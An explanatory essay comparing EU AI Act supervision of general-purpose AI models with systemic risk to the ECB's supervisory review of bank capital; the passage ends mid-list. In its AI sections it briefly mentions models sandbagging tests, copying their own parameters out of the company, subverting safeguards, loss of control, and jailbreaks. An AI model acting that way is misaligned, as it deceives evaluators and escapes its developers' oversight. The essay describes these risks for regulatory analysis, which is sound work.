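# EU AI Act oversight of general-purpose AI models compared with supervisory review of banks

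## The two regimes: who is supervised, by whom and under what rules

Large banks in the euro area and developers of the most capable AI models work under European rules that share a basic cycle. The firm assesses and documents risks that arise from its business. A public authority reviews the assessment and can demand changes if it finds the assessment or the safeguards too weak. In banking, the firm's part is the Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP), in which a bank works out what risks it runs and how much capital it needs to cover them. The authority's part is the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), a recurring assessment of the whole bank. The European Central Bank (ECB) carries it out for the largest banks. For AI, the EU AI Act requires a developer to assess and reduce its model's large-scale risks, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees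 how the developer does so.

The reasons for this arrangement are much the same in both fields. Banks know their borrowers and developers know their models better than any outsider does, so an authority doing the whole assessment itself would have to rebuild much of the firm's expertise. But the firm also gains from a favourable result, so its own assessment is not enough.

A bank uses its internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) to estimate whether it could survive its own losses, while an AI developer has to estimate the harm its model could do to other people.

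### Banks: a common minimum and a second layer

A bank lends mostly money borrowed from depositors, bondholders and other creditors. The rest is capital, the bank's own funds, which come chiefly from shareholders and retained profits and absorb losses before creditors do. A bank that has lent €100, of which €92 is borrowed and €8 is capital, can lose up to €8 before its debts exceed its assets.

The Capital Requirements Regulation requires every bank in the EU to hold total capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, with at least 4.5% in capital of the highest quality. Each asset is weighted in proportion to its risk. Under the standard method, a euro-area government bond denominated in euros has a weight of 0%, and a loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs at least €8 billion of capital.

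This kind of formula misses many risks. A bank that lends only to property developers in one city has the same minimum as a bank that lends the same amount, at the same risk weights, to firms across a continent, although one local slump could make the first bank fail. The minimum also requires no capital for losses on long fixed-rate loans when interest rates rise. The supervisor can therefore set a Pillar 2 requirement, a binding capital requirement for an individual bank on top of the minimum for all banks. If the ECB sets it at 2% for the bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, that bank needs €10 billion instead of €8 billion. The name comes from the framework that the Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and bank supervisors, published in 2004. Its three "pillars" were minimum requirements, supervisory review and public disclosure.

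In EU law the cycle rests on three articles of the Capital Requirements Directive. Article 73 requires banks to have sound processes for assessing and maintaining the capital they consider adequate to their risks. Article 97 requires supervisors to review those processes and evaluate the risks. Article 104 lists the powers supervisors must have when they find something wrong, including the power to demand more capital. A directive binds governments, not firms, so each country has to write these provisions into its own law, and the ECB applies the national versions. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly.

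The Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation of 2013 decides which supervisor a euro-area bank answers to. Since November 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the banks that count as "significant". A bank falls into that group if any of these conditions holds:

- its assets exceed €30 billion;
- its assets exceed 20% of its home country's economic output, unless they are below €5 billion;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country;
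- it has requested or received direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds.

The ECB can also add a bank because of its importance to the national economy or its cross-border business. It directly supervises about 110 banks, which hold roughly four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. National authorities supervise the smaller banks under the ECB's general oversight. The €30 billion threshold affects who reviews a bank, but banks below it must still carry out an ICAAP.

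### AI: the model with systemic risk

Most of the AI Act covers AI systems, meaning finished products, and sorts them by use. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A firm that adapts another's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

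Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. The stricter rules apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which do not qualify for the open-source relief.

Article 3 of the Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the model reaches many users or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be one that could spread at scale through products built on the model. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins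 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (August 2026).

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one institution will bring down others through the links between them. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal study of the concept, points out that the AI Act departs from this usage, since much of the harm it addresses arises from a model's interaction with society. He adds that financial cascades are well documented, as in the 2008 crisis, whereas the systemic risks of AI models remain speculative and diffuse. In his view, the category stands in for uncertainty about what the models might do, and the Act leaves much of the work of defining it to providers. He also criticises the all-or-nothing classification. Banking rules draw a less sharp line, since a bank below the ECB's threshold keeps its duty of self-assessment, whereas the provider of a model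 outside the systemic-risk class has no duty to assess systemic risk.

Training compute largely determines how a model is classified. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026, keeps the threshold set when the Act was adopted, under which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This is a practical trigger because a developer can calculate the number before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms can produce the same capabilities with less compute, and a fixed figure will in time include models that are no longer near the frontier. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

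Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, so the duty to notify can arise during training. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. Making this argument does not suspend the duties that come with systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, it treats those duties as having applied from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to its FAQ. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

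The Commission can also designate a model that no one has notified, or one below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, forms of input and output, and degree of autonomy. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. An AI provider needs no licence and may go ahead if it gives notice and meets its duties, whereas a bank needs authorisation before it may take deposits.

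Those duties stand in Article 55. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents and possible remedies, and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay;
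- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against theft, misuse and the like.

The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is its closest equivalent to Article 73 of the banking directive. Both provisions are a few lines long and leave the detail to documents with less legal force.

### The Code of Practice and "comply or explain"

For AI, that document is the 2025 Code of Practice, which thirteen independent experts drew up. Its transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk, who commit to a Safety and Security Framework (standing company-wide rules) and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model.

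Signing the Code is voluntary and brings only a modest legal benefit. European product law often grants a "presumption of conformity" to a firm that follows an official standard, so authorities must treat the firm as compliant until they show otherwise. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. The legislators therefore removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, takes the utmost account of the opinion of the board of Member State representatives, and publishes its assessment. Providers may then rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, and it found this one adequate in August 2025. According to the European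 Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance in other ways.

The European Commission's September 2026 list of signatories has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version had 28, and none of the eight organisations no longer listed is a large model developer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed at all, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* shortly before enforcement began. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list.

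A provider that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties as one that does, but it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and explain why they are adequate, and the Commission decides whether they are. xAI is in this position for transparency and copyright, and Meta would be for every duty that applies to its models. The difference between signatories and non-signatories is smaller than it may look, because the Commission can still find that a signatory without a presumption of conformity has broken the Act.

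Bank supervision uses a similar tool, the guidelines of the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works to make supervision uniform across the Union. Under the EBA's founding regulation, supervisors and banks must "make every effort to comply" with these guidelines. Within two months of a guideline's publication, each supervisory authority must state whether it complies or intends to comply, and give its reasons if not. The EBA publishes refusals. This procedure, which practitioners call "comply or explain", applies to the EBA's guidelines on the SREP.

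EBA guidelines are only partly like the Code. An EBA guideline applies by default to all its addressees, while the Code applies only to companies that sign it. The SREP guidelines set out how supervisors should do their work, so a supervisor that departs from them has to explain why. Under the AI Act, the supervised company has to explain itself. A provider outside the Code does not have to say why it stayed out, but it must show that it complies with the Act.

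### Dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office could not enforce them, and the Commission promised to treat signatories who had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The AI Office gained enforcement powers, including fines, on 2 August 2026. The Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and the formal powers as a resort for when dialogue is not sufficient. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models must comply from release. The ECB, by comparison, completed its first full SREP cycle in 2015.

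The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers took effect. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not postpone those for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe stressed in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. It also left Articles 51, 52, 53 and 55 unamended.

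The new Article 75 widened the AI Office's responsibilities. The Commission already had exclusive competence over general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the AI Office is now also the sole supervisor of AI systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group developed both, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model therefore comes under the same office as the model, but under different provisions. The new powers of on-site inspection in Article 75a are part of the rules on systems.

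### Separate origins

The two regimes developed separately. Supervisory review of a bank's own capital assessment came out of the Basel framework of 2004 and entered EU law in 2006. The euro-area debt crisis then led governments to move the supervision of large banks to the ECB. The AI Act began in April 2021 as a Commission proposal that contained no rules for general-purpose models. According to Carey, its structure comes from EU product-safety law combined with the protection of fundamental rights, and legislators added the model rules late, after ChatGPT had shown that one model could perform many tasks. The nearest legal precedent he names for the Act's use of "systemic risk" is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which uses the term without defining it.

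He cites financial law for contrast, and his account contains no evidence that the drafters copied the ICAAP or the SREP. Article 74(6) of the AI Act gives financial supervisors a narrow role, overseeing certain high-risk AI systems that banks and other financial firms use.

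## What a bank and an AI provider must put in their own risk assessments

An ECB guide fills in the detail of Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive for large euro-area banks, and the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice does the same for AI providers under Article 55 of the AI Act.

The ECB (2026) last revised its *Guide to the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP)* in July 2026. The guide's seven principles, with worked examples, reflect how the ECB reads Article 73. The guide has no legal force of its own. After reviewing about 130 of its guides, letters and other documents, the ECB stated in June 2026 that they create no new legal obligations. According to PwC Legal's *ECB SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), departing from a guide should not by itself lead to a supervisory reaction. A bank may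 therefore run its ICAAP differently, but the ECB will still judge whether the result meets Article 73.

### The bank's assessment

The ICAAP begins with an inventory of risks. At least once a year, the bank identifies every risk that could materially reduce its capital, in all its business lines and subsidiaries. It chooses its own definition of "material" and its own risk categories, and the ECB expects it to do more than copy the regulator's list. The guide lists examples: credit risk, market risk, interest rate risk outside the trading business, operational risk (such as system failures and lawsuits), and other risks such as pension obligations, loss of reputation and step-in risk. Step-in risk is the risk that a bank may feel compelled to rescue a connected company it has no legal duty to support. If one of these example risks is immaterial for a bank, the bank should explain why. It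 should assess the risks of outsourced work as though it still did the work itself.

The bank first identifies its risks gross, meaning before counting any safeguards. The ECB gives the example of a bank that would lose money if the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates changed. The bank may hedge this exposure with derivatives and hold no capital against it, but the risk stays in its risk inventory. The bank must then check that the hedge works and look for new risks it creates, such as the other party to the contract failing. The management body, meaning the bank's top executives and the directors who oversee them, decides which risks are material. For each material risk, the bank either allocates capital or documents why it does not.

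Next the bank estimates what it could lose. Suppose it has lent €10 billion. In an average year 1% of the loans default and the bank recovers 60% of the money owed on them, so its expected loss is €40 million. In a severe recession 6% of the loans default and, at the same recovery rate, the loss rises to €240 million. The bank needs capital to cover the additional €200 million, which is the unexpected loss. It also needs capital for the first €40 million, unless it has already deducted that sum from its capital.

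The result depends heavily on how severe a recession the bank assumes. The ECB prescribes no method, but it expects the bank's assumptions, taken together, to be generally at least as conservative as those in the internal models some banks use to calculate their legal minimum. Those models use a 99.9% confidence level, which means losses should exceed the estimate in only about one year in a thousand. A bank may use a lower confidence level if its other assumptions are stricter.

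A bank must include a risk in its assessment even if it lacks data or the risk is hard to quantify. In those cases it has to produce a conservative figure, using expert judgement if necessary, and the more uncertain the method, the more conservative the figure should be. The ECB is similarly cautious about diversification, the assumption that different risks will not all materialise at once. A bank whose credit, market and operational risks add up to a capital need of €5 billion might argue that €4 billion is enough. It should report both figures, but supervisors do not count the reduction in the SREP. Even the plain sum can be too low, because losses in one area can worsen losses in another.

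People who did not develop the methods must validate them. A large bank might have a separate unit for this, while a small one may only need separate staff within the same unit. The internal audit department cannot do the validation, since its job is to check the other control functions. The bank should also compare its past estimates with actual outcomes.

The bank then compares the losses with its capital in two ways. The economic perspective covers its present situation, usually with a horizon of one year, and disregards accounting rules. If the bank's government bonds are worth €100 million less than their book value, it deducts €100 million from its capital, although its accounts show no loss. Most of the capital it counts should be of the highest quality, and it should leave out instruments that absorb losses only once a bank has failed. In the normative perspective, the bank projects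 its official capital ratios at least three years ahead, under expected conditions and adverse scenarios. It should aim to meet the legal minimum and its Pillar 2 requirement throughout, even in a long downturn.

In an example from the guide, an interest rate rise of two percentage points reduces a bank's economic value by €100 million. The economic perspective shows the whole loss at once. In the normative perspective, the same rise lowers profits by €15 million, €13 million and €10 million over the first three years, so a bank that looked only at its official ratios would see €38 million of the loss in that time. The normative perspective can also reveal errors in the economic one. A bank with large shareholdings may have a risk model based on data from calm years. If a stock market crash in its three-year projection produces heavy losses, the bank knows that the model underestimates the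 risk and can correct it or hold more capital. In a clarification also from July 2026, the ECB (2026) noted that the normative perspective is more established among banks and reminded them to use both when deciding on matters such as dividends.

A bank should base its adverse scenarios on a yearly review of its own weak points. The scenarios have to be severe but plausible, and their economic downturn should be at least as deep as in official downside forecasts. The ECB also expects a reverse stress test at least once a year, in which the bank assumes that its business model has failed, for instance because its capital has fallen below the binding requirement, and works out what could have caused this. If one of the causes is likely enough, the bank has to prepare for it at once. The test can also reveal that the ordinary scenarios were too mild or left something out.

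The ECB wants evidence that managers use the results. Banks should submit examples of decisions in which the ICAAP played a part, such as those on product pricing, the division of capital between business lines, bonuses and individual loans. They should talk to their Joint Supervisory Team (the ECB and national staff who supervise them) before they publish any material change in dividend policy. Every year the management body signs a capital adequacy statement, which gives its view on whether the bank has enough capital and the main reasons for that view. The bank submits this statement, its capital plan and some standard data tables, together with its internal documents and a reader's manual that indexes them. It does not need to write a special "ICAAP report".

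### The AI provider's assessment

The Code's chapter is more detailed on some points than the ECB's guide. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has ten commitments, broken down into measures, and four appendices. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

A signatory first writes its Framework, which must contain a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, along with:

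- the points in a model's development and use at which the company will run additional, lighter tests;
- the criteria by which it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- estimates of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far;
- the allocation of responsibility for systemic risk within the company;
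- the procedure for updating the Framework.

For each model, the provider then carries out a full assessment before release. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse.
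- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

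To identify other systemic risks, the provider must also list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The provider then checks each risk against the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Because that definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, a provider could argue that a harm is not systemic if less capable models cause it too. Carey's criticism that the Act leaves providers to define systemic risk applies mostly to these other risks, because no signatory can drop the four named ones.

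For each risk, the provider develops scenarios and works out how the harm could come about. A scenario for a biological attack might start with someone who has harmful intentions but little training, and follow the stages of work at which that person would normally fail without expert help. The provider can then test whether its model gives that help. The provider also collects information that does not depend on the model, for example from scientific literature, incident databases, expert interviews and forecasts of technical progress.

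Model evaluations test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. They include question sets, practical tasks and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Human uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, to reveal behaviour no one thought to look for. The Code requires results that are accurate within the test, that hold outside it and that others can reproduce. That means, among other things, large enough samples and no test questions in the training data.

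Low test scores can understate a model's abilities. A model that fails a task may succeed with better prompts, extra tools or more computing time, and some models may deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The provider must therefore put at least as much effort into drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in its scenarios would. The test team needs access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also needs enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. The Code also requires qualified external evaluators to test the model, with some exceptions.

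The provider uses all this to estimate how probable and how severe each harm is. It can express the estimate as a number, a range or a description, such as "moderate" or "unlikely but high in impact". A range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros would come close to a bank's calculation, but the Code does not require them.

Safety mitigations, one of two groups of safeguards, limit what users can do with the model. The provider can remove dangerous material from the training data, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse certain requests, or initially give access only to vetted users. These measures must withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) or further training that removes the restrictions.

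Security mitigations protect the model, especially its parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with these numbers and suitable hardware could run a copy. The provider sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and a group of outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months' time and a budget of up to €1 million. Under the Code, insiders include AI models, since a model could copy its own parameters out of the company. Required measures include encryption, a register of every stored copy, background checks and isolated environments for running models. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters are already available for download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

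The provider writes up the results in the Model Report, which must contain:

- a description of the model, its development and expected use, and the way the provider intends it to behave;
- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- the risk estimates and all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
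- the safeguards, and the known limitations of the safety mitigations;
- any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers;
- an outline of how the provider plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Samples from the model's tests let its staff see what the model did, instead of relying only on the provider's scores.

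### Element by element

The Framework resembles the bank's standing ICAAP process, and the Model Report resembles the output of that process. The table matches the elements one by one.

| Element of the ICAAP | Counterpart for an AI provider | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Standing governance rules and methods | Framework | Close |
| Division of responsibilities between risk-takers, risk managers and auditors | The same division, under Commitment 8 of the Code | Close |
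| Risk inventory, before safeguards | Identification of systemic risks; comparison of the risks with safeguards and with the model's full abilities drawn out | Close, but the Code fixes four of the risks |
| Quantification of losses in euros | Model evaluations, risk modelling, and estimates of probability and severity | Partial; the estimate may be a word |
| Combination of all risks into one total | Judgement on the model's overall systemic risk | Partial; no common unit |
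| Economic perspective: capital against possible losses | None | None |
| Normative perspective: capital ratios over at least three years | None; forecasts of when models will reach higher risk levels are the nearest thing | None |
| Stress tests | Risk scenarios; attacks on the model's safeguards | Partial |
| Reverse stress test | Conditions under which the justification would fail | Partial; no duty to work backwards from a disaster |
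| Independent internal validation of methods | Standards for rigorous tests, internal assurance and external evaluators | Partial |
| Use in pricing, pay, limits and dividends | Decision whether to develop, release or use the model | Partial |
| Capital adequacy statement signed by the management body | Justification in the Model Report | Partial; no signature by the management body |

The two gaps in the middle of the table have the same cause. A bank's losses fall first on its own funds, so it can compare its potential losses with those funds in euros. Holding more money would not help an AI provider make a cyberattack on a hospital less likely, so the Code does not require a financial reserve. The provider must instead show that its safeguards make the harm acceptably unlikely or limited.

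The Code divides responsibilities in a way familiar from banking, where supervisors speak of three lines of defence: the business units that take risks, the risk managers and compliance staff who monitor them, and the internal auditors who check both. Under the Code, executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and may not also run research or product development. An audit function gives assurance to a board committee or a similar independent body. The Code presumes that a provider meets the measure if it adopts the whole arrangement and the arrangement suits its risks. A bank's management body must also sign a statement of its own view, while the Code requires only that the Framework and the Model Report pass the company's normal approval procedure.

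A bank's risk assessment is meant to shape more business decisions than an AI provider's. The Code makes one very large decision depend on the provider's assessment, because a signatory may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The ICAAP is also supposed to influence many small decisions, such as the price of a mortgage or a trader's bonus. The Code comes closest to covering pay where it lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture.

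The greatest difference in scope is that a Model Report covers one model, while an ICAAP covers the whole banking group. A bank with three business lines adds up their risks in a single assessment. A provider with three advanced models on the market normally writes three Model Reports, and may combine them only if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. If each model slightly increases the risk of cyberattacks, no measure in the Code requires the provider to work out the combined increase. The Framework covers all the models, but it contains rules rather than an estimate of their combined risk.

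### Loss records and laboratory tests

A bank's strongest evidence is its record of past losses. A large lender has data on thousands of loans over many years, and can check whether the share that defaulted matched its forecast. Supervisors also have long experience with the models banks build on such data. The ECB has a separate guide for models used to calculate the legal minimum for capital, and updated it again in June 2026, according to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions.

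A bank's record of past losses is less helpful for the rare events that capital is meant to cover. No bank has a thousand years of data, so an estimate of the loss in the worst year in a thousand depends on assumptions about how losses are distributed and how much they move together. For reputational damage or a large lawsuit, a bank may have little more than expert judgement. Banks therefore differ most from AI providers in assessing ordinary credit losses, and much less in assessing extreme events.

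A provider has no comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI models. Its tests measure whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, but not how many people would try or how often they would succeed outside the laboratory. A provider that puts a percentage on the risk has to fill these gaps with judgement, and the figure may look more exact than it is. The Code therefore calls for a safety margin, similar in purpose to the ECB's demand for more conservative figures where methods are uncertain. When setting the margin, the provider must consider how its tests and safeguards might fall short, for example by looking at how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This is a rudimentary form of the bank's comparison between forecasts and outcomes. Providers must also monitor their models after release and take account of incidents and near misses, so they may build up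 some of the missing record over time.

Test results can also become outdated quickly. Ten-year-old data on mortgage defaults still helps a bank, but an AI provider can change its model's capabilities within weeks by giving it new tools or more computing power for each answer. The Code treats such changes as grounds for updating the Model Report. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, whereas measuring a loan portfolio does not change its losses.

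A provider can test its safeguards more directly than a bank can test its capital, because it can attack its own model as often as it likes, while a bank cannot cause a recession to find out whether its capital would last. If a red team gets past a safeguard, the provider has direct proof of a weakness and can repair the safeguard and repeat the attack. Failed attacks are weaker evidence, because they show only that these testers did not find a way through in the time they had.

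### An example: Google DeepMind's Framework

Google, which signed the Code, publishes its rules as the Frontier Safety Framework through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. According to Google DeepMind's list, the first version dates from May 2024, more than a year before the Code, and the current one, version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm if the company added no safeguards. In its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described a risk assessment that systematically identifies risks, analyses the model's capabilities, and then explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code follows the same sequence. The company stated that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 added a new type of level, Tracked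 Capability Levels, in some areas of risk.

An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), describes the other changes. For misuse risks, the company raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, both of which a Security Goal under the Code must also address. Google DeepMind also merged misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, with the risks of models that carry out AI research. The Code includes both under loss of control. The analysis rates the update as an improvement overall, but criticises the thin new section on governance and the continued reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a written safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly.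 A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and it resembles the justification in a Model Report. For individual models such as Gemini 3 Pro, the company publishes test results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards.

The AI Office may have received more detail than a thin public section shows. The Code gives the office access to the unredacted Framework, while the public is entitled to a summary at most, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A framework that a company wrote for another law may also not cover everything in the Code. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. The company's summary of it covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but does not mention harmful manipulation, which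 the Code requires every signatory to assess.

The Code's wording also leaves companies some choice over how much to write. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, drafted a sample Framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's provisions. It had to interpret what a "high-level description" of risk processes should include, and it wrote separate sections on resources, risk culture, readiness for serious incidents and record keeping. A company could read the same phrase more narrowly.

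The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found them more complete than before, but some still lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its criteria go beyond the Code's in places. For example, a framework without numerical thresholds may still comply, because the Code requires risk levels to be measurable but allows qualitative estimates of the risk itself. Unclear decision authority would be a more serious defect in a signatory's Framework, because the Code requires the Framework to describe who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risk.

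## How each regime decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

Neither a bank nor an AI provider can remove all risk, so each has to decide how much may remain. A bank compares the losses it could suffer with the capital it holds. An AI provider compares its model with capability levels it has defined itself, then judges whether its safeguards are good enough for the level the model has reached.

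### Capital as a common unit

A euro of capital absorbs a euro of loss, whatever the cause. A bank can therefore express very different risks, such as a slump in property prices, a lawsuit and a rise in interest rates, as possible losses in euros, add them up and compare the total with its capital.

Within that calculation, the bank writes a risk appetite statement setting out which risks it wants to take and which it wants to avoid, then sets its own limits for individual risks, subsidiaries and business areas. The ECB expects a bank to decide how cautious its estimates should be by considering what losses it is willing and able to absorb over time, instead of mechanically aiming for a certain credit rating. Banks usually also keep a management buffer above the legal requirements. Each bank chooses the size of its buffer, and may want to reassure investors or keep paying dividends in a bad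 year.

Because the supervisor uses the same unit as the bank, it can express a disagreement as an amount of capital. Leaving aside the additional buffers that banks must hold, a hypothetical bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a legal minimum of €8 billion. In its ICAAP, the bank estimates that it needs another €1.5 billion for risks the minimum does not cover, namely its heavy lending to property developers in one region and its exposure to rising interest rates. The bank holds €9.6 billion, slightly more than the €9.5 billion it thinks it needs.

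The supervisor believes that the bank has assumed too mild a fall in property prices, and puts the additional need at €2.1 billion. It sets a Pillar 2 requirement of 2.1%, so the bank now needs €10.1 billion of capital and is €500 million short. The bank can sell new shares, retain profits, or cut its risk-weighted assets. If it cut them to €95 billion, its existing €9.6 billion of capital would be enough.

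The size of the requirement is realistic. The consultancy iason, in its summary of the 2025 SREP, puts the Pillar 2 requirement at around 2.1% of risk-weighted assets and the total of all requirements and guidance for 2026 at 15.6%. According to the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*, the banks it supervises still have strong capital positions. A higher requirement will therefore often reduce a bank's spare capital without forcing it to raise more.

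The additional €500 million works even if the bank still believes its forecast of property prices was right. Even if the supervisor worried about the wrong risk, the capital would still be there to absorb other losses, such as those from a lawsuit. The supervisor can also choose any amount, so a small disagreement leads to a small correction.

Extra capital will not repair an unreliable computer system or make a weak board competent, and a well-capitalised bank can still run out of cash. iason reports that the 2025 SREP also led to liquidity requirements for four banks and to qualitative measures in areas such as credit risk monitoring, the composition of governance bodies and IT continuity. Some of these measures resemble what the AI Office might ask of a provider, but the bank supervisor can also require more capital, as a general remedy, while the bank fixes the underlying fault.

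### Risk tiers and the safety margin

A provider that has signed the Code must set measurable risk tiers for each of the four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess. Each tier is a level of danger, defined by what a model can do. The provider may also include how the model tends to behave or estimates of the risk in the definition. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For other systemic risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

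The provider then has to explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that the risks are acceptable. The Code does not define "acceptable". Its glossary defines the acceptance criteria as those that signatories set down in their Frameworks and use to decide whether risks are acceptable.

Banking law specifies at least roughly how safe a bank should be, through the 8% capital minimum and the one-in-a-thousand-years standard in the models used to calculate the legal minimum. The Code has no equivalent. It allows a provider to estimate damage in euros, but contains no figure to compare the estimate with. For example, a provider might calculate a 1% chance each year that its model contributes to an attack costing €10 billion, which is an expected loss of €100 million a year. The Code does not specify whether that loss is acceptable.

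The provider must also add a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, users find ways around the safeguards, or the model subverts them. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, but no legal standard indicates how large it should be. The provider must give details of the margin in the Model Report.

In a second hypothetical example, a provider's Framework has a tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without expert help. The provider measures this with 100 test tasks and sets the tier at 50 solved tasks. Because its testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, it subtracts a margin of 10, so a model that solves at least 40 tasks counts as having reached the tier. Its new model solves 44. The Framework allows a general release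 at this tier only if the safeguards reliably stop misuse. In three of 50 attempts, the provider's red team gets past them and obtains working attack code.

The bank in the other example could cover its shortfall with €500 million. The AI provider cannot buy its way out. It has three options:

- **More safeguards.** It can improve its filters, train the model to refuse more reliably, and test again.
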